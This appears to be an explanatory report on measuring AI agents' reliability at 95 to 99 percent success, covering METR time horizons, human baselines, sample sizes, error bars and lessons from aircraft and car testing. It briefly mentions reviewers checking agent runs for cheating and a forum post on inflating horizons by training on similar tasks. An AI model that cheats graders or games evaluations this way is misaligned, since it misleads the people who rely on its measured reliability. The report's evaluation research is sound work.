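# Measuring AI reliability at 95 to 99 percent success

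## What a 99 percent success rate means and how task horizons are measured

An AI agent's success rate is the share of attempts at a stated kind of task that it completes correctly. An agent here means a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files, look at the results and try again. If a company gives an agent 100 bugs to fix and the agent fixes 99 of them correctly, it has a 99 percent success rate on that company's bug fixes. The figure does not apply to bug fixes elsewhere, let alone to other kinds of work.

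People often quote a success rate without stating the kind of task it covers, and the number means little without that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents inside the company finish different kinds of research work on their own. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring the training of new models, 35 percent for launching training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The rate also varies with the length of the task. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight. A range such as two to four hours is called a length band, and success rates usually can't be compared unless each is given with its length band.

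Most public comparisons of agents use a single number derived from success rates, the time horizon. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which evaluators predict the agent will succeed at a stated rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR publishes horizons for 50 and 80 percent success but not for 95 or 99 percent, though a good deal of real work needs an agent to be at least that reliable.

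### From timed people to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes about eight hours.

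METR bases a task's length on how long people take to complete it. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Human times spread out widely on the slow side, and the geometric mean keeps one slow person from dominating the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task in METR's later set of 228 typically had about four attempts, and that an expert's estimate replaced missing or unusable times for 29 percent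 of the tasks.

The agent tries each task several times because it can pass on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR later used six. A program grades each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets a success threshold meant to represent human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the grades.

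Each task then has a length and a share of successful runs. METR fits an S-shaped success curve to these points, with one adjustable number for its position and one for its steepness. The curve falls from near 100 percent on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

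Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon using p(t), the agent's average chance of success over tasks of length t, which they assume always falls as t grows. The horizon at success rate q is the length t for which p(t) = q. The definition applies equally to q = 0.5 and q = 0.99, though the data may not support an estimate at 0.99.

METR put the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) reported from METR's evaluation in *tdko's Shortform*. That gap is in line with the results of Kwa and colleagues, who found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons across the models they tested.

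All these numbers depend on which tasks were in the set, so each comes with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95 percent. METR simulates repeating the study by drawing tasks and runs at random from its own data, with some drawn more than once and others not at all, and refitting the curve. It does this thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies.

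METR's estimates of task horizons can have wide uncertainty intervals. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For the model's successor, Opus 4.6, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

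This kind of confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for wrong entries in the data. Label noise is the share of recorded results that are wrong. A false failure is correct work that the evaluator records as a failure, or any attempt at an impossible task. A false pass is faulty work or cheating recorded as a success. A couple of wrong entries in a hundred barely affect an estimate near 50 percent, but near 99 percent they can outnumber the real failures. For example, if two tasks in a hundred are impossible, a flawless agent scores 98 percent.

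### What the number does not mean

In a two-hour horizon, the two hours are how long a task takes people, which serves as a measure of its difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, cautions against reading the figure as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that ran all night without producing anything useful would not have a longer horizon as a result.

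In METR's sense, a long task is one whose later parts depend on what the worker found out earlier, such as tracking down a fault in a complicated system where each repair exposes a new problem. Combining short, independent tasks does not make a long one. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the work.

Task lengths are also based on the time taken by a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who has maintained the same code for years may need a fraction of that time, which makes horizons from different sources hard to compare. In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared METR's 80 percent horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with figures from inside two AI companies. Agents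 there reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam's own adjustment. Some of that gap probably reflects who was timed, since Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster than METR's professionals. He argues that the gap is too large for this to explain all of it, and the messiness of real work could plausibly explain the rest. Either way, a horizon measured on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee the same performance in a workplace.

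### One failure in a hundred runs, or one task in a hundred

A 50 percent success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. METR's figures for GPT-5 show a mixture of the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its runs on that last group, its overall success rate would be 50 percent, even though most tasks in the range had the same result on every run.

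The p(t) in the definition of the horizon averages over both tasks and attempts, so it doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or consistently on some of them. This is also true at 99 percent, where the difference may matter more to people who rely on the agent.

Suppose an accounting firm has an agent reconcile the books of 100 clients every week, and the agent gets 99 percent of them right. That same rate could mean that each client's books go wrong about one week in a hundred, or that the agent gets the same client wrong every week and the other 99 right, perhaps because that client records refunds in an unusual way.

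If errors are random, the firm can have the agent do everything twice and check any disagreement. Both attempts will be wrong only once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent. With the unusual client, a second attempt repeats the failure, and the matching answers make the wrong result look correct. That client gets bad accounts until somebody notices the problem, after which the firm can hand the client to a person and trust the agent with the other 99.

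The distribution of errors would also affect a trial before purchase. Suppose the firm tests the agent on ten clients for ten weeks. If errors fall at random, it has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one. If a single client causes all of them, the chance is 10 percent, and the firm could raise it only by adding clients, not by extending the trial to a year with the same ten.

Real agents do have blind spots like this. Kwa and colleagues gave three models routine jobs from one of METR's own software projects. One job was to write simple comments across ten files, which took the project's maintainers under five minutes. The models failed in all 30 runs, though they could consistently do another five-minute job from the same project. (An outside contractor needed 93 minutes for the comments, so the job was easy only for people who knew the code.) These models were from 2024, and newer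 ones may well manage that job. A buyer should still worry about the pattern, because someone who had tested only the other job would have concluded that the agent was dependable.

### Who needs more than 50 percent

A 50 percent success rate is useful for plenty of work. A programmer with a good set of software tests, for example, can run the agent, keep what passes and discard the rest. That rate is less useful when mistakes have serious consequences and checking the work takes nearly as much effort as doing it. In a note for METR on the method's limits, one of the horizon paper's main authors wrote that tasks that are both critical and hard to verify need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. So people can't hand over every task shorter than X hours to an agent with a 50 percent horizon of X hours.

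Jobs made of many dependent steps require even higher reliability. If an agent must get 20 steps right in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently, it will finish the job about 1 percent of the time at 80 percent success per step, 36 percent at 95, and 82 percent at 99. This model is crude, because agents and their users catch some errors, but it shows why an improvement from 95 to 99 percent can matter as much to a user as a much longer task horizon at 50 percent success.

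Commentators were alarmed when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of around 16 hours, and one worried that the model had outgrown the chart. Just afterward, in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance". He noted that there were no data at 95 or 99 percent, and that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if the threshold were 80 percent, and more at 95.

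He is right about the missing data, but the remark about room for improvement needs qualifying. A set of tasks that leaves an agent plenty of room to improve at 95 percent may still be unable to measure its 95 percent horizon, if too few of the tasks are the right length or too many are faulty. Requiring a higher success rate on the same tasks would have produced a shorter horizon estimate, which quite possibly would have been meaningless.

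### Why METR gives no 99 percent horizon

METR has written that measuring a 99 percent horizon accurately would take many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. METR also says the result would be far more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks.

Tasks for measuring a 99 percent horizon must be short because success falls with length. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks will reach 99 percent only on much shorter ones. Short tasks are hard to time. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human baselines, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a "ten-minute task" may contain four minutes of actual work. The METR note on the method's limits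 suggests about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, which is more than the 228 in METR's whole set at the start of 2026.

METR adds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but it doesn't establish how long the 99 percent horizon is today. The similar growth rates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the two figures are not fully independent.

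Very long tasks pose a separate problem. To show that an agent has a given horizon at some success rate, Kwa and colleagues explain, an evaluator needs many tasks of about that length on which the agent succeeds at about that rate. A 99 percent horizon requires a very large set of tasks that has almost no label noise and represents the full variety of the work. For a 50 percent horizon of a month, which they count as 167 working hours, the set can be smaller and can tolerate some label noise. But someone has to pay skilled people to work on each task for weeks, and the results are often too complex for a program to score, so people must grade them by hand, judging whether they are good enough to use.

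METR ran into the problem of task length first. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and its November update added tasks with far longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If agents keep improving, evaluators will face both problems at once. Measuring a 99 percent horizon of a few minutes requires hundreds of tasks that each take a few minutes. Once that horizon reaches a full working day, the evaluator needs hundreds of day-long tasks, with people timed on them and almost no grading errors.

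## How many tasks are needed

An agent must complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure to show that it succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, and about 60 to show 95 percent. Both numbers follow from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in a series of independent attempts. These are minimums. An evaluator needs several times as many tasks to give a good agent a fair chance of passing, and even more if the tasks resemble one another.

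### What a perfect score proves

If an agent fails a share f of all tasks of some kind, the probability that it completes all n tasks in a random sample is (1 − f)^n. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time will complete ten tasks without a failure 60 percent of the time, so a perfect score on ten tasks is weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is below 5 percent. An agent with a 5 percent failure rate will complete 59 tasks without a failure just under 5 percent of the time.

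Evaluators usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce a result at least that good less than 5 percent of the time. After a perfect score on n tasks, the highest failure rate they can't rule out is the f that solves (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 tasks therefore rules out failure rates above about 3 percent. Using the exact equation, evaluators need a perfect score on 59 tasks to show a success rate of at least 95 percent, 299 tasks for 99 percent, and 2,995 for 99.9 percent.

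An agent whose true success rate is 99 percent or lower has at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect score on 299 tasks. This doesn't mean that an agent with a perfect score has a 95 percent chance of being better than 99 percent. If an evaluator tested 1,000 agents and none was better than 99 percent, up to 50 or so could still pass wrongly.

METR's figure for a 99 percent horizon, about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band, is almost exactly the 299 that the formula gives. METR doesn't explain its figure, so the connection is our inference. If that inference is right, 300 is the minimum for each band, because it is enough only if the agent passes every task. To find the length at which success drops below 99 percent, an evaluator needs bands on both sides of that length. Since the evaluator doesn't know the length beforehand, the test has to cover several bands, and six would take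 1,800 tasks.

### Good agents often fail the test

Agents that meet the standard can also fail a test this strict. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5 percent fails half as often as the standard allows, yet its chance of a perfect score on 299 tasks is 0.995^299, or 22 percent. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99.9 percent has only a 74 percent chance of passing. Statisticians call this probability the test's power.

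The evaluator can raise the test's power by allowing some failures, but must then add tasks so that unreliable agents don't become more likely to pass. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from 59 tasks to 93 for a 95 percent success rate, and from 299 to 473 for 99 percent. The table gives our calculations for up to three failures. The last two columns show the chances of passing the 99 percent test.

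| Failures allowed | Tasks to show 95% | Tasks to show 99% | Agent at 99.5% passes | Agent at 99.9% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

Extra tasks greatly improve the 99.9 percent agent's chance of passing but only slightly improve the 99.5 percent agent's. To give the 99.5 percent agent an 80 percent chance of passing, the evaluator would need about 1,940 tasks and would have to allow 12 failures. With 300 tasks per band, the evaluator might be able to recognise an agent far better than 99 percent, but will usually miss one that is only somewhat better.

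The evaluator also has to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. Someone who runs 299 tasks, sees one failure and then adds 174 more to reach the next row of the table has given a bad agent two chances to pass. (Sequential tests do permit stopping early, but they set their thresholds to allow for it.)

Evaluators often want an estimate of the success rate more than a verdict. Suppose an agent fails 3 tasks out of 300. The observed success rate is 99 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or from one failure in nearly 500 tasks to one in 35. Someone deciding whether to check all of the agent's work or none of it might well decide differently at those two rates.

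### Error bars near 100 percent

That interval comes from the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. Most published error bars for language models come from a simpler formula, the normal approximation, which gives s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed success rate.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) did much to make error bars a normal part of testing language models, at a time when many developers reported only a score. Miller treated the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. This allows researchers to use ordinary survey statistics to calculate standard errors, compare models, and work out how many questions a study needs. The normal approximation works well for a test with thousands of questions and a score of 70 percent.

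The normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), breaks down for short tests and for scores near 100 percent. If an agent passes every task, s(1 − s) is zero, so the error bar has zero width, even though 20 successes in 20 attempts don't prove that the agent is perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real 20-question test of tool use. The paper also reports simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with known true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time.

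That shortfall is an average over all success rates, most of them far from 100 percent. It is much larger at a true rate of 99 percent with 300 tasks, where we calculate that the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true rate only about 80 percent of the time. In nearly all the misses, the whole interval lies above 99 percent, which makes the agent look more reliable than it is. This happens whenever the agent fails no tasks or one, which occurs about 20 percent of the time.

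Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements: the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays sensible near 100 percent, and a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all success rates are equally likely. They consider the exact method too cautious because its intervals are wider than necessary. For 3 failures in 300, the choice makes little difference, as the Wilson interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.9 percent. For deciding whether to trust an agent with serious work, the exact method's caution seems worth accepting in exchange for a guarantee that the interval is never too narrow.

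The rule of 3/n puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on one side, because only overestimating the agent's reliability matters, but standard software usually splits the risk between both ends of the interval. With that split, a perfect score on 299 tasks gives an upper limit of 1.2 percent for the failure rate, and the agent seems to have just missed the 99 percent standard.

### Reruns are worth less than new tasks

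All of this assumes independent results, but evaluators commonly run each task several times, and an agent that has solved a task once will probably solve it again. With METR's six runs per task, 300 tasks would produce 1,800 results. If all 1,800 were successes, they would support a claim of better than 99.8 percent reliability only if the runs were independent.

How much a rerun is worth depends on the correlation r between two runs of the same task. At r = 0, a failure on one run has no bearing on the next. At r = 1, every run of a task ends the same way. For n tasks with m runs each, the effective sample size is

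nm / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Running each of n tasks m times gives an effective sample size of nm / (1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between runs of the same task. This ranges from nm when r = 0 and every run counts in full, to n when r = 1 and the reruns add nothing. For 300 tasks with six runs each and a correlation of 0.7, it is 1,800 / 4.5, or 400, so six times the computing adds the equivalent of 100 tasks. Even unlimited reruns would only bring the total to 300 / 0.7, or about 429.

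A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question from two tests: GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. GPT-4o had the lowest correlation, on GAIA's hardest questions, where it got 7 percent right. GPT-5 got 44 percent of the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.63, and its correlations on the easier questions were 0.75 to 0.77. METR's results for GPT-5 near its 50 percent horizon fit this range. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and succeeds half the time on the rest, the correlation is 0.67.

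The correlation between runs of the same task may be even higher for a newer agent. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks. The agent fully completed 42 tasks on all five runs and two tasks on four runs, and it never fully completed the other six. We calculate a correlation of about 0.93 from these results, which means the 250 runs provide about as much information as 53 independent runs.

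With a fixed number of runs, then, it is better to spread them over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of the average score into two parts. The part due to random variation between runs shrinks with the total number of runs, but the part due to differences between tasks shrinks only with the number of tasks. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 400 runs spread over ten. This comparison ignores the higher cost of new tasks. A rerun needs only computing time, while someone has to write a new task and, for a time horizon, pay people to attempt it. That is a good reason for METR to use several runs per task, as long as nobody counts the repeated runs as new tasks.

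All the measured correlations also come from agents that fail far more than 1 percent of the time. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time leaves few failures from which to estimate r, and a perfect score leaves none. Reruns improve the estimate of the success rate almost as much as new tasks do if the remaining failures are random, but not at all if they come from a few tasks the agent can never do. The evaluator can at least find out which is the case by rerunning the failed tasks.

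### Tasks that resemble one another

The same formula applies to different tasks with something in common, such as ten bugs from one program, where m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation within a group. Anthropic, summarising Miller's work, reports that accounting for such groups can make standard errors on popular tests more than three times as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a threefold increase means that 900 grouped questions give the same precision as 100 independent ones.

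*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on two well-known tests. The first, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems, many of them variants of the same template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much a small model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants of each of ten templates. For the ten-template sets, error bars that treated the problems as independent were no wider, and the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

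The second test, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used the public results of 129 agents and found that tasks from the same project are only weakly related, with a typical correlation of about 0.03, compared with 0.74 for variants of a template. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects provided only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

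These correlations make a large difference to a 99 percent test. Suppose an evaluator has 300 tasks in 30 groups of ten. If the groups are software projects, with a correlation of 0.034, the tasks provide as much evidence as about 230 independent ones. If they are variants of 30 templates, with a correlation of 0.74, they provide only as much as about 39, and a perfect score would show only that the agent succeeds more than about 93 percent of the time. The exact figures could differ for an agent that rarely fails, but they illustrate why an evaluator gains little by reaching 300 tasks the easiest way, which is to change the details of existing ones.

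An evaluator can't always correct for this afterwards. A standard method is to estimate the error by resampling whole groups of tasks from the test. When Qiu tried this with tasks from two software projects, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 53 percent of the time. With one project, the intervals never contained it, because tasks from a single project give no information about how projects differ. Qiu got much better intervals by taking the correlation from earlier results, and results from ten earlier agents were enough to plan for a typical new one.

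### Failures in rare kinds of task

Diversity matters most when an agent's failures are concentrated in a few unusual kinds of task. Suppose an agent handles all of an office's work correctly except jobs that involve two calendars with different holidays, which make up 1 percent of the work and which it always gets wrong. If the evaluator draws 300 jobs at random from all the office's work, the formula from the start of this section still holds, and the chance of drawing none of the calendar jobs is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

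Now suppose the evaluator picks 30 kinds of job at random, in proportion to how common they are, and writes ten examples of each. The test again has 300 tasks, but the chance that it misses the calendar problem is 0.99^30, or 74 percent. Writing 100 examples of each kind would bring the total to 3,000 tasks, but the chance would still be 74 percent.

Evaluators seldom sample tasks at random from real work. They write tasks they can think of and leave out those that are awkward to set up or grade automatically. A kind of task that nobody thinks of won't appear, however many tasks the test includes. METR asks for highly diverse and realistic tasks because an evaluator could otherwise miss the type of task that the agent fails at in actual use.

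Rare kinds of task also limit how much a developer can improve an agent by fixing the failures a test reveals. If an agent always fails ten kinds of task, each making up 0.1 percent of its work, a random test of 300 tasks has a 26 percent chance of including any particular kind, so it will probably reveal two or three. Once the developer fixes those, the agent will score perfectly on the same 300 tasks even though most of the ten problems remain, so measuring the repaired agent requires a new set of tasks.

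### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Engineers encountered these limits decades ago, with far stricter targets. Critical aircraft software was commonly required to have a failure probability of one in a billion on a flight of up to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test this by running the software. Software that just met the target on ten-hour flights would run for about 10 billion hours before its first failure, or 1.14 million years on one computer. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

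These two NASA researchers also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers repair each fault as they find it, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. For one program, the fitted line reached the target rate after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the later faults so rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should expect a 50 percent chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. So for a 50 percent chance of a billion failure-free hours, one must first observe a billion failure-free hours. By the same reasoning, an agent with a perfect score on 299 tasks has about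 an even chance of completing the next 299 without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula for a perfect score to self-driving cars, counting each mile as one attempt. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

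They also calculated that, once deaths do occur, estimating the death rate to within 20 percent of its value would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. By the same formula, an evaluator would need about 9,600 independent tasks to estimate an agent's 1 percent failure rate with the same relative precision. If self-driving cars really cause 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, showing that they are safer would take 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance.

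A 99 percent success rate is a very modest target by comparison, and nothing in this work implies that it can't be measured. In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Cheaper computers had already made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judged the answers were correct. Grading errors cause the same problem for agents near 99 percent. Long tests are less economical for agents, though, because people have to write each task, while an aircraft control program takes in ten or more new inputs every second.

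### Counting what is already known

The calculations for cars assume that nothing is known about a vehicle except how far it has driven. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argued that developers usually have other evidence, such as simulations and proofs that a simple emergency-braking system works, and proposed a way to include it without exaggerating it. The assessor states only a limited belief, for example 90 percent confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The calculation then uses the least favourable of all the more detailed beliefs consistent with that statement.

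With that strong belief, 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, are enough to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With only 10 percent confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers behind the reply, defended this approach as more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first.

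The same method works for agents. Suppose an evaluator is 90 percent confident, before any testing, that an agent fails at most one task in 1,000. By our calculation, 83 tasks without a failure, instead of 299, would then be enough to show a success rate of 99 percent. If the evaluator were only 10 percent confident, it would take 569 tasks.

The saving depends on what justifies the 90 percent confidence. For a car, it might rest on a safety system simple enough to verify separately. For an agent, the evidence would probably be its results on similar tasks or the record of earlier models from the same company. That evidence might justify 90 percent confidence that the agent fails fewer than one in 20 tasks, but it probably couldn't justify the same confidence for one in 1,000 unless someone had already run a test as large as the one the evaluator hopes to avoid.

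The saving also depends on having no failures. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the cars cause one death and the assessor wants to show a rate below about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor with no prior opinion would need 1.15 billion miles, while the one with the strong belief would need 3.9 billion, because the method allows for the belief being wrong.

The last condition is that the system and its surroundings stay the same, which is rarely true for agents. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles and the company then updates the software. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, the car needs no further miles. At 99 percent confidence, it needs another 19 million, and at 80 percent, it needs 170 million, more than twice the original requirement. Moving the car to a different city has the same effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context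 Changes* (2026) extends this approach and warns that reusing old evidence without examining it leads to overconfident claims, while discarding it all wastes information and makes testing more expensive. AI companies replace their models every few months, and customers use them on work that no evaluator has seen. A new model usually does better on average, but to reuse the old model's record, an evaluator has to be nearly certain that the new one is no worse on the tasks in question.

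## Timing people on long tasks, and what it costs

METR pays people to attempt tasks and times them, which works reasonably well for jobs of an hour or two. It has relied mostly on estimates for jobs of a day or more, and timing people on a full set of month-long jobs would cost tens of millions of dollars.

### How METR makes a baseline

METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR, and those who do software tasks have more experience than the others. The same program grades the contractors and the agents.

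METR asks its contractors to work as fast as they can. Lee reports that it pays them at least $50 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. A flat hourly rate alone would give contractors a reason to work slowly, which would make every task look longer and inflate every agent's horizon.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, which took people 2,529 hours. On tasks that take seconds, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95 percent. On the longer tasks they succeeded in 286 of 558, or 51 percent, so METR has to pay for about two attempts at a longer task to get one usable completion time. METR's companion paper on HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the longer tasks, reports 563 baselines and more than 1,500 hours on 189 tasks.

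These failures are hard to interpret. The contractor may have lacked a necessary skill, lost patience or misread the instructions, or the task itself may have been faulty. METR leaves out all failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. If one professional finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after five, METR records the task's length as two hours.

If nobody succeeds, or METR has other reasons to distrust the times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. Nguyen and Fithian count 29 percent of the tasks, or about 66 of the 228, as having an expert's value. Long tasks are more likely to be among them. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 had estimated lengths. By our calculation, that leaves about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks without a usable time,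 or one in five, compared with more than four in five of the long ones.

### How METR ran out of long tasks

METR's March 2025 test set had 170 tasks, 14 of which took eight hours or more. The best model that month had a horizon of about an hour, so the set had plenty of harder tasks to show the limit of its ability. Over the following months, most of the new leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, complained that only 14 of METR's tasks were of that length (a different 14 from the eight-hour tasks). A developer who trained a model on a handful of similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to, could therefore raise its horizon noticeably, which is the gaming that the title refers to.

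Fourteen tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely on their own. If an agent passes seven of them, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 23 to 77 percent. Even a perfect score would rule out only success rates below about 81 percent. METR's fitted curve gives a narrower range because it also uses the results on shorter and longer tasks, but the estimate depends on the curve having the right shape.

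In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised another 53, changing the human times for 26 of those. The set now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on five of them, down from six.

The new tasks narrowed the intervals considerably. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a new interval of about 3 to 12 hours. The interval's upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But most of the new precision came from tasks nobody had timed, and the interval doesn't account for the chance that the lengths assigned to them are wrong.

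Other models' horizons changed more. GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Most of the new estimates still lay within the old confidence intervals, which is a reason to trust the intervals more than any single estimate.

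Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and the interval around METR's estimate for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, the longest tasks METR had tested took people about 30 hours, so the upper limit came from extending the fitted curve to more than twice that length. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

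Choices of method also began to matter more. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a mistake in the regularisation, a setting that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. The correction probably explains why Becker gave a figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 while the chart soon showed 12.

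On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned about measurements above 16 hours. It added no newer models until it had longer tasks, which arrived in November with the next version of the task set, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America reports that TH2 also added more open-ended work that calls for judgment. METR again used difficulty estimates alongside human baselines.

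### What errors in human times do to a horizon

METR's curve treats each task's length as exactly known, whether it comes from six timed people or one expert's guess. Ofir Reich, who posts as ErnestScribbler, tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). Reich carried the uncertainty in the human times, including that from few attempts and from tasks nobody completed, through the whole calculation. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14 percent.

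That is a small change for such rough data. The reason is that random errors largely cancel. If one task's recorded length is too long and another's is too short, the fitted curve ends up in nearly the same place. (It does become flatter, which does more harm to an 80 percent horizon than to a 50 percent one.)

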